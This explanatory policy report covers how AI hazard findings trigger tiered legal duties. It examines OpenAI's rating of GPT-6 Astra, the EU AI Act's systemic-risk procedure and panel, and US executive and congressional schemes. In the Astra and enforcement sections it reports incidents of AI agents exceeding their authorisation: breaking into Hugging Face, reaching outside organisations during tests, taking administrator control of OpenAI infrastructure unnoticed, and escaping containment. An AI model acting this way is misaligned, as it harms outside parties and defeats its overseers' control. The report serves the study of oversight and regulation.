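# Independent assessment of AI hazard levels as the trigger for tiered legal duties

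## What does it mean to assess an AI hazard before legal duties attach?

Several governments place heavier legal duties on the developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models than on other software companies. These laws sort models or developers into tiers, each with defined duties. A legislature can set the boundaries in advance with a number, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Alternatively, experts can examine a model and judge how dangerous it is, and officials can then apply the duties that fit the finding. Some countries protect wildlife in this order, with biologists assessing how close a species is to extinction before the government decides whether to protect it. Under proposals for independent assessment of AI, an expert body outside the company would judge how dangerous a model is before any extra duties apply to its developer.

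### Capability, hazard and risk

"Dangerous" is too loose for this purpose because it can refer to what a model can do, the harm it could cause, or the harm people should expect from it. *Capability* is what an AI system can do when competent people prompt, equip and test it. *Hazard* is the system's potential to cause a given kind of harm, regardless of how likely that harm is in use. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of that harm, given who uses the system, how exposed others are and what safeguards apply.

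Suppose a model can find undiscovered flaws in software and write exploits, the programs that use such flaws to break into computers. The developer first releases it with safeguards. It has trained the model to refuse requests for attack code, automatic filters screen for misuse, and only vetted security researchers can use the model's full abilities. A year later, the developer publishes the same model without these safeguards. The capability is the same, and so is the hazard, the potential for breaking into a bank or hospital network. The risk has gone up, because a criminal who once had to trick the model or steal it can now download it. Risk can also change while the model and its safeguards stay the same, for example when hospitals repair the flaws it could exploit.

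Test results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show the same separation between hazard and risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI ran that test with fewer restrictions than ordinary users face, and it suspects that Astra had been exposed to some of the flaws in training. On separate tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ExploitBench score is evidence about hazard, while the refusal rate bears on risk, since a higher refusal rate would not change the hazard.

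Lawmakers can attach duties to hazard or to risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used hazard. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by their performance at dangerous tasks, and that a model met the definition even if users received it with safeguards in place. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) prefer to base tiers on risk. They argue that users' abilities and the wider environment determine how much of a threat a capability poses, so assessors should model the path from capability to harm. They concede that capability tests are easier to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating likelihoods. Those advantages matter a good deal before release, when nobody has yet seen who will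 use the model or how well its safeguards hold up. But a government cannot tell from a hazard finding alone how strict to be with a developer whose safeguards are good.

### From evidence to duty

Several steps lie between a test result and a legal obligation. Testers collect evidence. Assessors then make an *assessment*, a finding of fact and scientific judgement about the hazard level, which by itself imposes no duty on anyone. *Designation* is the legal act that places the model or its developer in a tier. The duties of that tier then apply, and officials later review whether the placement is still right. Evidence and assessment are roughly the scientific part of this process and the later steps the political part, but value judgements enter the scientific part too.

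Assessing an AI hazard involves value judgments, starting with the choice of what to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to rate its own models, concentrates on abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework that year because the risks of persuasion did not fit this definition. Experiments could not have determined whether the threshold should be thousands of deaths or hundreds.

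An assessment can depend on which kind of error the assessor would rather make. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats. OpenAI's warning level for the test is 80%, the score of an expert consensus. Astra scored 63.33% on the questions it answered, and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher figure because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. With that adjustment, Astra passed the warning level on three of four such tests, rather than two, and OpenAI rated it accordingly as a precaution. Counting refusals as correct makes sense if missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, but that is a value judgement, even though it looks like ordinary test scoring.

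Deciding how much hazard or risk is too much is a political choice. Caputo and colleagues give the example of a scheme that accepts a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. Scientists can estimate the chance of harm, but their estimates can't determine what chance is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues add that governments have so far left that decision to the companies. The duties raise similar political questions, because delaying or restricting a model also holds back any good it would have done, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

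Reviewing a model's tier means re-examining the evidence, because a model can become more capable after its assessment without any retraining, as users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. New results are a scientific matter, but deciding whether they justify moving a model up or down a tier involves the same judgement about acceptable danger as the original designation.

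### What sets the duties off

The *trigger* is the fact or finding that moves a model or developer into a tier. The simplest trigger is a *proxy threshold*, a cutoff on a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for hazard, such as revenue, number of users or training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Order 14110 used an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for general-purpose models, and the European Union presumes that a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP belongs in its upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and an official can check the figure afterwards. Neither step requires agreement on what counts as dangerous. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself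 a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold can become a poor measure of what lawmakers cared about. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given capability with less compute, and a fixed threshold then misses models that lawmakers meant to cover.

Lawmakers can make legal duties depend on the developer's own finding about how hazardous its model is. The developer has the model first and can test it during training, but it has a conflict of interest because a finding of high hazard would bring it more duties. An outside body avoids that conflict but depends on the developer for access to the model. The European Commission, for example, can place a model in the upper tier after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of scientists. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for designating "covered frontier models" by their cyber capability.

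### How developers rate their own models

Developers were sorting their models by hazard before most of these laws existed. OpenAI published the first version of its framework for doing so in December 2023. The April 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Much of the definition of Critical in cybersecurity concerns zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

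| Level | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | What OpenAI requires of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a bare goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be adequate |

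Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has its own levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Caputo and colleagues describe different organisations' approaches as divergent and sometimes incompatible, so one company's rating does not automatically translate into another's.

At OpenAI the rating begins with automated tests, each with a warning score that the company sets in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed a level, decide that it has not, or ask experts to study it further. The scores alone do not settle the decision, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The group then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group may seek an opinion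 from independent experts but does not have to.

OpenAI can also change the rules. It once promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, it dropped that promise and left itself room to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's text is narrower, allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met those conditions. The ratings now also matter beyond OpenAI, because in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements of California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

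### The classification of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used the Critical level in practice in the summer of 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cyber capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor the rest for risky behaviour.

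The announcement followed an attack in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra had no part in the attack, but on 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that the new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

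On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Its strongest evidence came from trials in which its own experts gave the model a goal and some tools but no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the sandbox in a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and 12 more hours to do the same in the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reported that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" but doesn't quantify "many" or "hardened". Someone who gave more weight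 to Irregular's results could have defended the less severe rating of High.

OpenAI was less exact in following its own procedure. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework, but two weeks later it rated Astra using a definition almost identical to the old one. The rule about halting development was not clearly tested either. OpenAI continued some work on Astra in August, while its official position was still "cannot rule out", and it later announced in a single post that Astra was rated Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

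OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company decided for itself what to hold back. The general version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to The Indian Express, in *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures. The same article reports that an experimental version of Astra had gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice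 immediately. An assessment made only at release would come too late for a hazard of that kind.

OpenAI used the Critical level again on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, by the company's account, the model had already helped build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessments inside the company. The announced subjects are alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), safeguards and monitoring, which bear more on risk than on the hazard level, and OpenAI still assigns that level.

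With Astra, OpenAI reached a finding that delayed its work and cost it money, even though the evidence allowed a milder one. This counts in favour of letting developers rate themselves. But OpenAI also wrote the definition, chose the restrictions and judged them sufficient. If a "Critical" finding triggered months of delay by law, a company in the same position would have a strong incentive to stay at "cannot rule out" for as long as the wording allowed. This raises the question of who should make the finding when legal duties depend on it.

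## How does the EU decide which AI models carry extra duties?

The European Union uses a training compute threshold to identify most of the models that carry extra duties, and judges the rest individually. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP must report it. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it seems just as capable. A panel of 60 scientists can warn the Commission about such a model and advise on its classification, but cannot impose the duties.

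### How a model enters the upper tier

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces the Act's definition beside the text. It covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the Union market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition mixes hazard with risk, because a model's reach depends on how many people use it rather than on what it can do.

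Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, makes capability the main test. A model carries extra duties if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute matters only because a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

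The presumption applies only above the compute threshold, so a developer can't cite a training run of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as proof that its model is outside the tier. If the model has high-impact capabilities, the developer must notify the Commission just as it would above the threshold. But Article 51 gives no benchmark score for deciding whether a model has those capabilities, so in practice a developer below the threshold judges its own model, with the same conflict of interest as any company that rates itself. The Commission can add benchmarks or change the compute threshold through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make the old figure outdated. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in July 2026.

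The test is also relative. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model belongs in the tier if it is one of the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact. Which models belong can therefore change as the technology advances and society adapts to it. OpenAI's High and Critical levels, by contrast, describe specific capabilities, regardless of how many other models share them. Under the EU's approach, a model could drop out of the tier because newer ones had overtaken it, even though it could still give a criminal the same help as before. The Commission could justify that result if defences had improved in the meantime, but comparing the model with newer ones would not show whether they had.

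### Notice, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or after the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first. The two weeks can start before training ends because large training runs take considerable planning, a point the law firm Pinsent Masons takes from the Act's preamble.

With its notice, the developer may argue that its model, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks even though it meets the condition. Under the Commission's guidelines, this argument should rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the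 tier. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The Commission may also designate a model with systemic risks if it learns of one that the developer has not reported. It may do the same on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces those criteria, which include the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, the results of capability evaluations and the number of registered users. The annex doesn't say how much each criterion should weigh, so two officials could reach different answers about the same small but very capable model without either of them misreading the law.

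A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months and only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### What the upper tier requires

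Every provider of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. (Under the Act, a provider is a developer that puts a model on the market under its own name.) For models in the upper tier, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm or break its rules. The provider must also assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure against cyberattack. It can demonstrate compliance through an approved code of practice or a European standard. Otherwise, it has to satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

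None of these duties requires a provider to get official approval before releasing a model. A provider whose model is wrongly placed in the tier therefore spends money and staff time, but the mistake doesn't by itself delay the release. This makes a rough proxy such as compute more acceptable. A scheme that required approval before release would need a more accurate trigger.

However, the duty to run thorough evaluations applies only to models already in the upper tier, so the best evidence on whether a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP belongs there may not exist until someone has decided that it does. The Commission can obtain evidence by demanding documents or testing the model itself, but it first needs a reason to look at that model rather than at hundreds of others, and supplying such reasons is one of the panel's main jobs.

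### The scientific panel

Article 68 requires the Commission to choose the panel's members for their scientific or technical expertise in AI and their independence from AI providers. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone in their work on the panel. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 caps the panel at 60 experts with renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of European Economic Area countries (the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). None of these countries may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if a suitable candidate applies. In *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission also asked for a PhD or equivalent experience.

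According to the European Commission, most of the experts work in academia, and the others work in bodies linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI research, is a member.

During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. An expert who breaks these rules can lose their seat. The ban covers the expert's own employment and contracts, so it does not clearly apply to an expert whose employer sells testing services to an AI company. That conflict would have to be handled through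 the declaration of interests.

The regulation does less to separate the panel from the Commission. The Commission selects the members and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The secretariat comes from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The panel can't adopt its own rules of procedure without the secretariat's agreement. Members may start work on an alert at any time, but the Implementing Regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so alerts they start themselves appear to be unpaid. Experts can still reach a conclusion the Commission dislikes, but the Commission controls much of the time, money and information they would need to do so.

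### A model below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and sells it across the EU. The company concludes that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, so it sends no notice. Several panel members then see results from outside testers suggesting that the model can find and exploit software flaws about as well as models in the upper tier. The table shows what would have to happen before the company owed the extra duties, assuming a full panel of 60.

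| Step | Who decides | What it takes | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the company for documents | The Commission, after the AI Office assesses the request | Support from a third of the panel (20 members) | Two weeks for the AI Office's assessment |
| Issue a qualified alert | The panel | A simple majority of members (31) | None |
| Open or close the matter | The AI Office | A complete alert, with reasons | Two weeks |
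| Designate the model | The Commission | The Annex XIII criteria | None |
| Reassess the designation | The Commission | New reasons from the company | No request for the first six months |

Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must include a contact point at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Good public test results could be enough to support an alert, so the panel's members might not need the company's documents.

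If the results were ambiguous, the panel would need more information, but it can't demand any from the company directly. Only a rapporteur, a member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task, can ask the AI Office for help. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and may refuse it, giving reasons. If it agrees and the Commission sends the request, a company that ignores it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq, which publishes briefings by law firms.

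Only the rapporteur and two contributors would see the answer, for a limited time, and the AI Office could withhold it if it foresaw a security or confidentiality problem. The other 57 members would have to vote on the alert without reading the documents themselves. This protects the company's secrets but makes a majority harder to win when the public evidence is thin. The difficulty also depends on the panel's voting rules. The Implementing Regulation allows a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object count as agreeing.

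If 31 members support the alert, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to investigate or close the matter. The two weeks begin once the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first. If it investigates, it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can request documents or evaluate the model under Article 92. Panel members can take part in such an evaluation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel would also advise the Commission on its measures.

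If the evaluation confirms the outside testers' findings, the Commission may designate the model, but the law doesn't require it to. Once the model is designated, the company owes the duties of Article 55. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to investigate, but the Commission has no deadline for designating the model. The two periods in the table add up to four weeks, and the company's reply, the evaluation and the Commission's decision could each take much longer. Meanwhile, the company could keep selling the model under the ordinary duties.

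Article 52 mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but not after an alert that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, which is the kind that best fits this case. Article 51 itself refers to qualified alerts without distinguishing between them. This gap in the drafting probably matters little, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and treat the alert as evidence. The legal ground it chooses could matter more to the company. If the Commission found that the model had high-impact capabilities all along, the company would have missed its two-week deadline for notice. A decision that the model's capabilities or impact were only equivalent to high-impact capabilities would avoid that accusation.

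### The record to November 2026

The duties of the upper tier began to apply on 2 August 2025, before the panel had any members. The Commission's call for experts ran from June to September 2025, but it did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Nobody could therefore issue a qualified alert for the first ten months. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began only on 2 August 2026.

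By that date it already had incidents to look at. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express).

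The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set, according to Mondaq, dealt with safety and security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that all the major AI companies had received questions about their safety and security measures, and that companies were not spending enough time and resources testing their models.

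On 9 October the Commission called the panel to a special meeting on loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. Five days later Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews account relayed in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin does not independently confirm this account.

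The European Commission has since confirmed the requests, and the panel contributed questions to them, according to *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed in response. This shows that the panel could influence the Commission's questions within months of being appointed. But those questions helped the Commission enforce duties, and they don't show how the panel would help classify a model.

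The companies may dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, since the models escaped during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, Constantin reports. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 partly supports the Commission's position, because the duty to assess and reduce risks includes risks that stem from a model's development. The article does not settle whether that duty covers a model that is not yet on the market. If the lawyers are right, a developer could learn before release that its model is highly hazardous and have no extra duties under the Act until it put the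 model on the market.

At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither the European Commission's report of the meeting nor its page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions a qualified alert or the designation of a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An alert could exist without the public knowing, since the rules on publication cover the panel's opinions and recommendations but don't clearly cover its alerts. A designation would be harder to miss, because the model would have to appear on the public list. The public record therefore shows no case in which the procedure has caught a hazardous model below the threshold, but this is weak evidence about whether it can, because the panel is less than six months old.

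Some member states want more capacity to evaluate models than the panel provides. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* describes a letter in which Finland and Estonia called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, shortly before EU leaders met on AI in November 2026. Hungary had pressed in October for a team of independent evaluators who would already have security clearance. The Commission has the legal power to evaluate models and can ask panel members to help, so the governments seem worried about whether it has enough people and equipment to do the testing.

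## How do the United States and other governments decide who carries extra duties?

The United States has a federal scheme for judging how dangerous an AI model could be, but developers take on no legal duties as a result. The main bill in Congress would impose duties, but it sorts developers by size. California, New York and South Korea also start from training compute or revenue. Two international groups of scientists assess what AI can do and what harm it could cause, but neither can place a model in a tier.

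### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had begun a limited release of Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument between administration officials worried about national security and others who opposed regulation. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before its release, and the final order cut this to 30.

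The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified set of tests, or benchmark, for advanced cyber capability. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order sets no waiting period before public release.

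Because the benchmark measures capability, a model can be covered however good its safeguards are. The threshold is therefore a test of hazard, though only of hacking. A model that gave novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon would rate High under OpenAI's framework, but it would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. Biological misuse is already a concern for developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Anthropic said in September it had stopped several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

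The order is less clear about who decides on individual models. It gives the NSA Director the "determination", but the preceding sentence is about where to set the threshold, and the clause on individual models refers only to "the Federal Government". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the Director both decisions, and objects that no outsider would be able to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while federal agencies with security clearance keep the final decision. This would separate the assessment from the designation but take some extra time and money.

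Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that publishing the benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. But she points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and that outside researchers can't check whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently. Even some developers may not know what the threshold is, since the order provides for sharing assessments with them only "as appropriate".

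A secret threshold is easier to defend while the scheme is voluntary. The order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and a developer that disagrees with a designation can decline to hand over the model. The developer could not use the order to challenge the designation in court, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. If a designation carried legal duties, a company would need to know the threshold to plan for it or contest a finding.

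### Has the government designated a model?

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework under which developers submit models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, the framework was ready on schedule. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen its details before a briefing that day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported that the framework was final.

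Those announcements were about the framework, and the government has not said publicly whether the NSA Director also set the threshold by the deadline. He probably did, because the framework would be hard to operate without one, but nobody outside the government can confirm this. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered.

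By early December 2026, no model was known to have been publicly designated a covered frontier model. The best candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI submitted for review before its release in September. Submitting a model doesn't make it covered, since developers can use the process to find out whether it meets the threshold. Astra's Critical rating for cyber capability makes a designation plausible, but OpenAI's definition of Critical may be quite different from the NSA's threshold.

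No designation has been made public, but the government may have made some without disclosing them. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish review results or say who took part. In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The EU, by contrast, must publish its list of upper-tier models.

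The scheme could also miss hazardous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

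### How voluntary is the review?

Some critics argue that the review is already a form of licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public use. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

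OpenAI then changed its plans for GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, and it said publicly that it had done so at the government's request. Altman said that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress infers that the action against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, so that companies were no longer free to refuse a request. (Its article is by Adam Conner, who also wrote the October piece on the unpublished framework, so the two are not independent criticisms.)

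The evidence supports part of this argument. The government delayed GPT-5.6 by at least 12 days without a statute, published criteria or any right of appeal. But both episodes came before the framework was finished in August, so neither shows what happens to a model once the NSA designates it. Astra later went through the review, apparently without any request for changes. No developer is publicly known to have refused to take part, so whether the scheme is voluntary has not been publicly tested.

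The White House's AI accord is a separate voluntary agreement, so it applies only to the companies that signed it and not to equally capable developers that didn't. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

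### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would create binding federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model belongs in its upper tier. Developers of such models fall into three tiers, which Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, describes as follows.

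| Tier | What puts a developer in it | What the developer owes | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training a frontier model | A published report on each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years | The duties above, plus a published framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it must follow | An auditor certifies that the developer follows its own framework |
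| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years | The duties above, plus access for assessors to its operations and records | Every six months, a licensed assessor judges whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate |

A large developer can pass its outside audit by following every line of a weak framework, but a very large developer has to show that its framework is good enough. The very large developer's assessor is an *independent verification organisation*, a private body that the Department of Commerce licenses to assess developers' safety practices. The developer chooses and retains the organisation, which could weaken the organisation's independence. The organisation must send its result to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't see a bad result first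 and hold it back.

The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A judgement about a particular model would then have direct legal force, regardless of its developer's size. But a politician would make that judgement, and King mentions no requirement for an expert finding first. The power is also limited to extreme cases, so a developer whose new model was clearly more hazardous than its predecessors, but posed no imminent danger, would stay in the same tier with the same duties.

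The tiers grew out of an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft required audits twice a year for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would have certified the auditors. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also have given CAISI a firm legal basis and $100 million a year for three years.

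The FRONTIER Act instead puts a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing, and requires the six-monthly assessment only of much larger companies. CAISI, which is part of the same department, would have no regulatory role. King thinks CAISI should still develop shared testing methods, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

### Size comes first, assessment afterwards

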